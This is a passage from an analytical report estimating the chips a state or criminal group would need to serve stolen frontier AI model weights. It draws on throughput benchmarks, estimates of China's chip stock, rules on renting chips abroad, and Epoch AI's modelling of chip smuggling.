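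Fast replies take more chips for the same reason. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of this on Huawei's Ascend 910. With 96 conversations per chip, each user got about 20 tokens a second and the chip produced 1,943 in total. To give each user 67 tokens a second, the researchers had to cut the batch to 8 conversations, and the chip's total fell to 538. The tradeoff gets worse at higher speeds. *InferenceX Articles*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs public tests of AI chips, describes one setup in which making replies ten times as fast cut the output per chip by a factor of 30. Twenty tokens a second is faster than most people read, so a thief who is short of chips would presumably serve people slowly.

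### Throughput on Huawei's chips

Zuo and colleagues, who work for Huawei and the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow, ran R1 on 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix384, Huawei's system for linking chips across many racks. They used 96 chips for prefill and 160 for decode. Each chip has two processor dies in one package, the version usually called the 910C. The figures below compare these chips with Nvidia's on the same model, in tokens per second per chip.

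| Chip and setting | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H800, DeepSeek's own test | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| Ascend 910C, Huawei's test | 5,655 (6,688 with perfectly even loads) | 1,943 |

The two DeepSeek rows show that its live service reached only half the prefill speed of its own test and 80% of the decode speed, so Huawei's figures would probably shrink in real service too. Huawei's figures come from prompts of uniform length, and the decode figure assumes that when the model guesses an extra token ahead, the guess is right 70% of the time. If its speeds fell by the same proportions, a 910C in real service would process about 3,400 tokens a second in prefill and 1,550 in decode, still within a fifth of what DeepSeek got from an H800.

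Outsiders can also reach these speeds. In May 2025, less than ten weeks after DeepSeek described its system, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reported matching it on 96 rented H100s. On prompts of 2,000 tokens, it reported about 2,800 output tokens a second per chip. The team worked from DeepSeek's description. A thief who takes the weights without the developer's serving software doesn't get such a description, though the general method has been public since then.

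### From 25 million users to 50,000 chips

R1 is an early-2025 model, and a stolen frontier model would probably be larger. The best public stand-in is Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. It has 1 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for any one token, according to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — H200 vs MI325X* gives its speed on Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processor with more and faster memory. With requests of about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, and each user getting 24 tokens a second, one H200 handles 1,059 tokens a second.

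That figure counts input and output together, so only a ninth of it, about 118 tokens a second, is text the model writes. In the formula, one combined speed therefore replaces the two in the bracket.

Now suppose that a thief wants to offer such a model as a general assistant, on these assumptions:

- 25 million people use it every day and make ten requests each.
- Each request has 8,000 input tokens, including documents and the earlier conversation, and 1,000 output tokens. That comes to 90,000 tokens per person and 2.25 trillion tokens a day.
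- The chips are H200s running at 1,059 tokens a second, and each counts as one H100e.
- *k* is 1.5, somewhat above DeepSeek's 1.23, in case a single day in February was unusually even.
- *u* is 0.75, a little below the share of its test speed that DeepSeek kept in decode.

A load of 2.25 trillion tokens a day is 26 million tokens a second. At 1,059 tokens a second per chip, that takes 24,600 chips on average. Multiplying by *k*/*u*, which is 2, gives about 49,000 chips.

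The estimate depends most on the assumed speed. If the thief served the same 250 million requests a day as efficiently as DeepSeek served R1, and 56% of the input again came from stored results, it would need about 4,100 H800s on average. Doubling that as before gives 8,200, a sixth of the first answer. R1 has a third fewer parameters than Kimi K2.6, but this can't explain much of the difference because the two models activate a similar number for each token. Most of it probably comes from reusing earlier results and running large linked clusters, whereas SemiAnalysis' H200 figure assumes that the chips process every prompt from scratch. The same demand could therefore take from 8,000 to 50,000 H100e, depending on how good the thief's engineers are and how repetitive its users' prompts are.

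### Three fleets

Three round sizes are enough to compare build time with remaining lead. In the table, the low end of each range uses SemiAnalysis' speed for the H200 and the high end uses DeepSeek's. An agent here is a model that works through a long task in many steps, making a new request at each one. The table assumes it makes 100 requests an hour for eight hours. VentureBeat (2026) puts a standard programming request of this kind at 10,000 input tokens, and the table adds 1,000 output tokens.

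| Fleet | People making ten requests a day | Agents working an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100e | 2.5 to 15 million | 26,000 to 170,000 |
| 50,000 H100e | 25 to 150 million | 260,000 to 1.7 million |
| 500,000 H100e | 250 million to 1.5 billion | 2.6 to 17 million |

The smallest fleet is more than twice the size of the one DeepSeek used at its busiest moment in February 2025. It would be enough for a government's ministries, or for a security service running tens of thousands of agents to look for software flaws. With 50,000 H100e, a thief could run a popular national service or provide AI agents to a good part of one industry. Only the largest fleet could support everyday use across a country of China's size, or run millions of agents. Epoch AI estimates that xAI held about 660,000 H100e at the end of 2025, so the largest fleet would take the equivalent of three quarters of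 a leading American developer's chips for this one model.

### What makes the answer larger or smaller

Longer reasoning is the quickest way for demand to outgrow a fleet of chips. If the model in the example wrote 10,000 tokens per request, most of them hidden reasoning before the answer, each request would take about 4.5 times as many chip-seconds at DeepSeek's speeds. The factor is less than ten because reading the request takes the same number of chip-seconds as before. With the hundredfold increase in inference that Ord considers, the table's largest fleet would have roughly the capacity its smallest has now.

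Long contexts also lower each chip's speed. Zuo and colleagues got 2,733 tokens a second from each chip when the prompt and the answer were 1,024 tokens each, but 1,943 with prompts of 4,096 tokens, because fewer of the longer conversations fit in memory at once. This affects agents most, as they carry their whole history from step to step, although the system has already processed much of that history.

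A model with three times as many active parameters needs roughly three times as many chips, so the ranges in the table should be a third as large for such a model. Model size is the hardest term to check from outside because closed developers don't publish it.

The number of chips needed to serve a model also falls over time, sometimes very quickly. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, through its first six weeks. On Nvidia's B200, with each user getting 50 tokens a second, throughput rose from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt. At the paper's figure of 2.17 kilowatts per chip, throughput per chip rose from roughly 650 to 1,080 tokens a second on the same hardware.

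A thief would get only part of such a gain. Thousands of hours of engineering went into V4, much of it by outsiders who could download the weights and publish their improvements. A thief would benefit from improvements to general serving software, but would have to tune the stolen model without outside help because the model is supposed to be secret. V4's designers also changed its structure so that the stored context at a million tokens takes a fiftieth of the memory it otherwise would, while a thief would have to use the stolen model's existing structure.

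One saving that does carry over is storing the weights less precisely. Zuo and colleagues converted R1 to 8-bit whole numbers, without retraining it, so that it would run fast on Ascend chips. They compared it with DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks, and its scores were mostly within a percentage point, some higher and some lower. It scored 71.66 against 71.77 on graduate-level science questions, and 63.80 against 63.44 on programming. Even lower precision would save more memory but would be more likely to make the answers worse.

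### Why an H100e isn't a fixed amount of service

The examples so far have used Nvidia chips that each count as exactly one H100e. A real Chinese fleet would mix different chips, so it would matter that the unit ignores memory bandwidth. Epoch AI converts chips to H100e by their total processing power, a measure from the American export rules that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

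The table below uses Nvidia's specifications for the H100 and H200. The figures for the B300 and for the bandwidth of Huawei's chips come from Epoch AI, and the arithmetic speed of the 910C is the one Zuo and colleagues used.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Bandwidth per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 3.35 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
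| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

Going by bandwidth alone, 50,000 H200s would decode as fast as 30,000 B300s or 75,000 Ascend 910Cs. In H100e, the H200 fleet counts as 50,000, the B300 fleet as 102,000 and the Ascend fleet as 57,000. Counting in H100e would therefore make the B300 fleet look about twice as capable as the H200 fleet, though the two might be about equal for writing answers.

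SemiAnalysis' tests of R1 suggest that bandwidth is often the better guide, though not always. At 50 tokens a second per user, with input and output again counted together, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens a second per chip and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports 1,779. The B300 is 1.8 times as fast, close to its 1.7-fold advantage in bandwidth and far below its 3.4-fold advantage in arithmetic. But if speed per user doesn't matter, the B300 peaks at 15,868 tokens a second and the H200 at 2,965. That 5.4-fold gap is larger than the B300's advantage in either bandwidth or arithmetic. The B300 can do arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which the H200 can't, and huge batches make good use of this.

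Memory size can matter more than both. In the same test at 50 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports only 74 tokens a second per H100, a thirteenth of the H200's speed, even though the two chips do arithmetic equally fast. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory and R1's weights take up 671, so the model has to be split across servers and the chips have to pass data over slower links. Differences in software probably also account for some of the gap.

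The way chips are connected also affects how much each one can produce. On Kimi's trillion-parameter models, SemiAnalysis measured 8,980 tokens a second per chip on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips into one machine, when each user received 64 tokens a second. At about the same speed per user, it measured 1,178 for a B200 and 673 for an H200 on the separate eight-chip servers that most buyers have. The firm warns that systems with separate chips for prefill and decode are hard to compare with the rest, so the true gap may be smaller. The results still give reason to expect less output from a fleet of assorted smuggled servers than from the same number of H100e in one modern data centre.

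Judging by the table, Huawei's 910C looks better for inference than its H100e suggests, and the 950PR looks worse. Zuo and colleagues report that the 910C generates more tokens per unit of arithmetic than Nvidia's H100 or H800. They credit their serving system, but the chip also has about a quarter more memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic, and it generates slightly fewer tokens per unit of bandwidth. The 950PR, which makes up about half of Huawei's expected output in 2026, has slow memory because fast memory is scarce in China, and Huawei designed it for prefill. The slow memory matters less if the fleet has enough other chips for decode. DeepSeek used about 42% of its chips for prefill, so 950PRs could probably make up roughly that share of a fleet before adding more stopped being useful.

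It seems reasonable to count one H100e of 910Cs as roughly one H800 when both have good software. With the discounts for live service, the example with 25 million users needs about 9,600 of Huawei's chips, or 7,300 H100e, compared with 8,200 H800s. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to do worse in practice than their H100e suggests, because CANN, the software for programming them, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei's good result came from a large team working on a single model, so Epoch's view is safer for a model that has just arrived.

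### Getting a stolen model to run on Ascend

How long a chip's software takes to support a new model depends a lot on whether the chipmaker had time to prepare. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software could run them on the first day, according to Shan and colleagues. Zuo and colleagues published their results for R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips in June 2025, five months after R1's release. In April 2026, Huawei's software supported DeepSeek V4 on the day it came out, and DeepSeek served part of its own traffic on Huawei chips from the start.

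That record makes Ascend look better suited to running stolen models than it is. DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Ascend in mind, and Huawei could hardly have had everything ready on the first day without preparing beforehand. An American developer has no reason to design for Huawei's chips, and Huawei wouldn't see the model before it was stolen.

The American chipmaker AMD's experience with V4 is probably a closer parallel. On the first day, AMD's MI355X produced only one or two tokens a second for each user, which is too slow for a public service. AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster within a month, mostly by replacing slow stopgap code with code written for the chip. In June, they still couldn't spread V4 over several servers with separate prefill and decode, as the most efficient services do.

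A stolen model may also run but give wrong answers. One of Nvidia's own programs was written as if V4 Pro had the same internal dimensions as earlier DeepSeek models. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that would have caught the mismatch, and for about a week the program produced corrupted output without crashing. Shan and colleagues eventually fixed it themselves. A thief can compare a stolen model's answers with those from the developer's public service, unless the model is unreleased.

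A fair guess from these cases is that an unfamiliar American model would take about one month to get working on Ascend chips and three months to run efficiently, with perhaps half the expected speed in between. On Nvidia chips, the delay should be days or weeks. The thief can adapt the model while the chips are still arriving, so this work adds nothing to a build time of six months. The delay matters most to a thief who already has enough chips. For example, a ministry with 5,000 H100e of idle Ascends would have a build time of one to three months, while the formula alone gives zero.

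## Counting the chips the thief already has or can rent

A thief who orders more chips on the day of the theft still has to serve its first users with the chips it already has. At CoreWeave, chips took about three months to go from sale to service in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners. CoreWeave plans its data centres around the arrival of new chips, so it probably gets them running faster than most owners. Smuggled servers arriving in small batches would presumably take longer.

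Chips that are already running don't need that wait. DeepSeek's servers switched tasks every night, so the switch can't take more than a few hours. Copying the weights to many sites and testing them there would take longer, perhaps days or weeks for a large fleet once the software works. So for the first month or two, the thief's fleet can't be much larger than *S*, however many chips are on order.

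### China's total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies China had about 2 million H100e altogether.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the other two thirds, the chips that Chinese companies bought legally or from Huawei. It puts them at just over 5% of the world's stock. The world had about 20 million H100e, so these chips came to a little over 1 million. Adding the smuggled chips brings China's total to about 1.7 million.

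A separate count, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, finds 1.8 million H100e inside the country:

| Chips in China | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| Other Chinese makers | 1,195,000 | 204,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 101,000 |
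| AMD | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Smuggled, mostly Nvidia | 378,000 | 452,000 |

The two counts aren't independent, since ChinaTalk took its figures for Huawei and for legal Nvidia sales from Epoch. But ChinaTalk includes chips from Alibaba and smaller Chinese makers, which Epoch leaves out, and its estimate for smuggling is lower. Combining Epoch's smuggling estimate with ChinaTalk's figures for everything else gives 2.0 million, which fits Epoch's "roughly a third" and is probably the best single estimate. Epoch's 90% range for smuggling alone would put the total between 1.7 and 3 million. Chips that arrived during 2026 would add to this total.

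China's share of the world's computing power also depends on which chips are counted. Epoch's 5% covers only chips that Chinese companies own openly. ChinaTalk gets more than an eighth because it adds smuggled chips and about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, for a total of 2.8 million H100e.

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total from demand instead, and its result matches the supply count, but the match is weak evidence because the result depends heavily on one assumption. Its author, Nick Corvino, estimates that China's AI services keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. He assumes that chips in service are busy 55% of the time, which makes 431,000, and adds 128,000 for training, for a total of 559,000. He then assumes that 20% of all the chips China has acquired are at work at a given moment, which gives 2.8 million.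 Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and assuming 30% would give 1.9 million.

The last step also seems to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of chips doing any work, but the total he divides by 20% already includes chips waiting for requests. Dividing only the working chips (about 270,000, including training) would have given 1.4 million. His intermediate figure of roughly 560,000 is more useful here, because it estimates how many chips China needed for everything it was running.

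### Good and bad chips in the stock

H100e is least accurate for the H20. Nvidia designed this chip for China with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, to stay within the export rules of the time, but gave it fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. If each H20 decodes as fast as an H100, China's stock has the decode capacity of 3.3 million H100s instead of 2 million. The H20s would need stronger chips for prefill, which China also has.

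Other parts of the stock are less useful than they look. The A100s and A800s are a generation older than the H100. Huawei's chips, more than a third of the total, have the software problems already described. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, and neither count excludes chips that have burnt out.

The chips are also split among dozens of developers, which makes it hard to gather enough for a leading training run, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025) in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. This matters much less for inference, since each copy of a model can run separately. DeepSeek's decode units had 144 chips each. One Chinese dealer in smuggled chips described orders of 200 or 300, so a single customer of that dealer could already run a copy efficiently.

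### How much of it a thief could use

The 2 million H100e is a combined total for all companies based in China, not the holdings of the Chinese state or any one company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives no breakdown of the total and warns that the category doesn't mean government ownership.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is probably one of the largest holders. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* repeats a report that it spent roughly $12 billion on Nvidia chips in 2025. How much computing power that bought depends heavily on the type of chip. By Epoch AI's figures, $12 billion would buy about 150,000 H100e in H20s, or nearly 700,000 in the newer servers that American prosecutors say smugglers diverted to China. Some of ByteDance's chips may also be outside China.

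A Chinese ministry with stolen weights would therefore need companies to cooperate. The government already presses them to buy Chinese chips, so it could presumably tell a few of them to host the model and wouldn't have to seize their chips. A company could replace the model behind its own chatbot with the stolen one and keep serving the same customers on the same machines.

Some work is harder to replace. In ChinaTalk's demand estimate, services for business customers use about 50,000 H100e, and most of those customers could probably switch models. Recommending videos and products uses another 30,000, and surveillance, military and industrial work uses perhaps 45,000. A stolen language model can't do most of the work in those last two groups, so running it on their chips would mean shutting down some of those services.

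There may also be spare chips. If China had 2 million H100e and needed only 560,000, most of the stock was in transit, in reserve or badly used (or Corvino missed a lot of demand). ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes a glut around 2024, after many companies gave up training their own models. It also describes clusters that Chinese media called "fake". But the spare capacity may not have lasted. Corvino estimates that AI use grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, and without more efficient software, the 431,000 H100e serving users would have to grow to more than 2 million within a year.

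No source measures how much of the stock a thief could use. The shares below are assumptions, applied to a total of 2 million.

| Case | Usable share | H100e | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 40,000 | A few trusted companies lend machines in secret |
| Middle | 10% | 200,000 | The big cloud companies move many of their chatbot and business customers to the stolen model |
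| High | 30% | 600,000 | The government gives the model priority over most other uses of AI |

The low case is low because the thief needs secrecy, and every company that takes part has engineers who would know about the model. In the middle case, business services would supply about 90,000 H100e, including the chips they keep free for busy periods, and the rest would have to come from chatbots and spare chips. The high case takes slightly more chips than Corvino thinks the whole country had in service, so it is hard to imagine outside a national emergency unless the spare capacity exists and works.

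With 40,000 H100e, the thief could immediately run the smallest of the three fleets (5,000) but would be 10,000 short of the 50,000 fleet. The middle case covers the 50,000 fleet four times over but is 300,000 short of the largest. Only the high case would give China enough existing chips to serve its whole population.

### Renting chips abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies also use about 1 million H100e that they don't own, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives much wider bounds, from 670,000 to about 9 million. The lower bound is based on deals that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the true figure is probably near it. For the upper bound, she started with the world's 20 million H100e and subtracted chips that their owners don't rent out, chips sold to China, and chips that American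 AI developers use.

A few deals are known in some detail:

- ByteDance arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, as Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports. It was also considering more than 7,000 in Indonesia.
- Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract for 15,000 B200s with a Japanese provider, and the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 chips of the same generation in Indonesia, according to Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*.

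At 2.5 H100e per chip, these come to about 150,000 H100e, less than a quarter of King's lower bound. Much of the rest probably comes from ByteDance's arrangement with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, at the southern tip of Malaysia. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) credits that arrangement with making Johor the world's second-largest AI hub. ChinaTalk treats the Johor cluster as the biggest unknown in its estimate of rented chips.

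Satellite pictures give a rough idea of how much computing capacity the region can hold. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts one Johor campus at 584,000 H100e in October 2026, twice as many as in January. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* puts a site in Indonesia at 84,000 H100e. Epoch doesn't name a tenant for either site, so neither figure can count as Chinese capacity.

### The rule of November 2026

All this renting was legal until late 2026, even from data centres inside the United States. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that covers foreign data centres. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed, if the data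 centre later uses them for such a customer.

The limit works out at about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work count as one. Operators with Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chip supplies. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

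A thief might get round the limit by renting from several providers. Seven contracts of 750 H100s each would be enough for the 5,000 H100e fleet, and the chips could sit at different sites because copies of a model don't have to exchange data to serve different users. The department might still treat the sites as linked, and providers now have to check who owns their customers. Reaching 50,000 H100e this way would take 67 contracts, which would be hard to hide.

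How much the rule reduces renting depends on enforcement, says Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. Chinese AI companies were trying to secure foreign capacity before the rule, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia has set its own limit and won't sell to buyers who rent more than half their chips to Chinese companies. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would also cover data centres inside the United States, has passed the House but not the Senate.

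### Why stolen weights are safer at home

Even where renting is legal, a foreign data centre is a risky place to run stolen weights. Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor their customers' work but have the technical ability to do so. American law also lets the government collect intelligence about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, which Tan thinks is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent outside the United States. But Oracle is an American company even when its machines are abroad, and smaller providers that depend on Nvidia for more chips have good reason to cooperate with Washington.

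According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand. Moonshot owned that model and later published its weights, so a provider that snooped couldn't have done it much harm. But a provider that found a secret American model on its machines would have evidence of a theft. It could hand over the files and close the account the same day, and the thief would lose those chips.

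Rented chips can help a thief who never puts the weights on them, because a company that moves ordinary work to Malaysia frees chips at home for the stolen model. ByteDance planned to use the Aolani chips for research outside China and for its foreign customers, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Without them, some of that work might need chips in China. If the November rule works, it should therefore also reduce the usable share of chips at home. If Chinese companies lost half of the 1 million H100e they rent and moved that work back to China, they would need 500,000 H100e for it, more than twice what the thief has in the middle case.

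### Thieves with few chips

It is harder to establish how many chips thieves other than China own, since Epoch's data on chip owners has no separate entry for Russia or North Korea. Working out what such a thief would have to pay is easier.

A criminal group that stole a model as large as Kimi K3 would need 40 H100s, in five servers of eight, to hold one copy. Renting them would cost about $1,900 a day at $2 an hour per chip, the rate Epoch AI assumes for H100s. Buying 40 chips would cost about $2 million, judging by one smuggler's order of 2,400 chips for $120 million. A successful gang could afford to rent or buy that many, and it may want the model only for its own use.

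A government such as Russia's could want the 5,000-chip fleet for its ministries. Renting it would cost about $88 million a year, and buying it about $250 million. The November rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran and North Korea, so a Russian company trying to rent that many chips openly would face the same limit as a Chinese one.

Such a thief can't reach wide deployment with money alone. If it starts with 750 H100s and buys 300 smuggled ones every month, it would take about 14 months to reach the 5,000-chip fleet, too late for a lead of about eight months. The 50,000-chip fleet would take almost 14 years.

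## Estimating what smuggling and legal imports add each month

China can add far more than 300 smuggled chips a month. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips during 2025, or 40,000 a month. Nobody can measure smuggling directly, so the 90% interval is wide, from about 16,000 to 107,000 a month. The US government also approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but hardly any had arrived by the summer.

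### From known cases to a total

A smuggled chip has to be diverted from a legal supply chain outside China and then sold to a buyer inside. Epoch AI estimated total smuggling once from the chips diverted and once from the chips sold, then combined the two estimates. It used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a range of possible totals.

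The estimate from outside China starts with a list of chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted in 2024 and 2025. The list totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that.

The larger case involves servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the company, including its co-founder, over the alleged diversion of about $2.5 billion of technology to China, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Epoch AI estimates the servers held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. Prosecutors say most of the servers reached China, but they put a figure of only $510 million on those that did. The case is ongoing, and Epoch counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion in its model.

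The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100e. They may not have gone to China, so the model assumes that anywhere from zero to 50,000 did. Megaspeed says it complies with the rules, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). The US government put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2026.

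To turn this list into a total, Epoch AI has to guess how much of it is true and how much smuggling went unreported. The estimate from inside China relies on guesses about how many sellers there are and how much each one sells.

| Input | Middle value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reported diversion that is accurate | 80% | 61–94% |
| Share of all diversion that anyone detected | 25% | 10–80% |
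| Sellers in China, 2024 | about 75 | 38–150 |
| Sellers in China, 2025 | about 63 | 20–200 |
| Chips per seller per year | about 1,600 | 204–12,000 |
| Share of smuggled chips that pass through such sellers | 82% | 57–96% |

(The ranges are 90% intervals, except for chips per seller, where it is 95%. The middle values for sellers and their sales are geometric means of the ranges.)

The first calculation can be done roughly by hand. Three quarters of the Supermicro servers, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and everything else on the list add up to 191,000 H100e. Taking 80% of that, to allow for false or exaggerated reports, leaves 153,000. If this is a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000.

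Almost all the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. If investigators and reporters found 80% of the smuggling, the 153,000 they found implies a total of 191,000, and if they found 10%, the total is 1.5 million. These totals are close to the ends of the 90% interval for this half of the estimate, which runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI guessed 25%, partly by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It sensibly chose a higher rate than for some other illicit trades, because an investigator who catches a regular smuggler often learns about earlier shipments.

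The estimate from inside China relies on journalists who contacted sellers. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100. If 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips a year, that would be about 120,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so the estimate divides this figure by 82%, which gives roughly 146,000 chips for 2024. The model allows for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when one firm reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. For 2024 and 2025 combined, the estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

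Epoch AI averages the two sets of simulated totals, giving more weight to the diversion cases because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to the resale figure, despite that figure's lower weight, because both sets include a few very high totals and averaging them raises the median.

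Averaging also narrows the interval, perhaps by more than the evidence justifies. The two halves of the estimate agree partly because they include some of the same chips. Three of the brokers' deals appear in both halves, and some of the chips on sale in China in 2025 may have come from the Supermicro servers.

### Monthly rates, and why the estimates differ

Epoch AI splits its total into about 159,000 H100e in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, or about 13,000 a month in 2024 and 40,000 a month in 2025. Most of the increase came from better chips, as smugglers moved from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, to its newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200. The average smuggled chip went from 0.9 H100e to 1.7, while the number of chips rose by about two thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000.

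H100e overstates how much faster Blackwell chips write answers, so the inflow of useful decode capacity grew less than the threefold rise suggests.

Two other groups estimated the flow before Epoch did. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers 2024. ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025.

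| Central estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e in 2024 | 103,000 | | 159,000 |
| H100e in 2025 | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e per month in the year covered | 9,000 | 26,000 | 13,000, then 40,000 |

The gap is wider in H100e than in chips because the groups assume different mixes of smuggled chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes about 83% were Hoppers, while CNAS assumed about 67%, with more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumes roughly half were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumed a larger share of H100s. Later evidence fits Epoch's mix better, because the Supermicro case and the Financial Times' reporting both involve many B200s.

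All three estimates are well inside one another's intervals, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch's resale calculation uses CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers and their sales. If CNAS misjudged a typical seller's sales, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an analysis by Isabel Juniewicz, who found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $18,000 per H100e, the price of the Supermicro servers, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, such as differences in how the two countries classify goods. But if even half of it is smuggled AI servers, about 90,000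 H100e came through Malaysia alone, and a total of several hundred thousand looks reasonable.

Searches of public records for individual chips find much less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, or less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow, and they are better evidence that the trade continues than of its size.

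The only figure for 2026 is rough. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal article, cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that smuggling provides about 22% of China's AI computing power this year. If that is a share of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count, which includes rented chips, it comes to about 620,000 H100e. That is close to Epoch's total for the end of 2025, but it doesn't show whether monthly smuggling has risen or fallen.

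### Could smugglers bring in more after a theft?

A government that had just stolen a frontier model would want chips badly and could pay for them. The events of spring 2025 were a rough test of how the market responds to extra demand. The United States restricted the H20 in April, and by July traders had sold more than $1 billion of other restricted chips in China, according to the Financial Times. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100e, or 15,000 a month. Demand for smuggled chips seems to have fallen when the United States lifted the H20 restriction, which suggests that buyers' needs had been driving sales. But the documented sales are well below Epoch's estimate of 40,000 a month for the whole year, so they don't prove that the total flow jumped.

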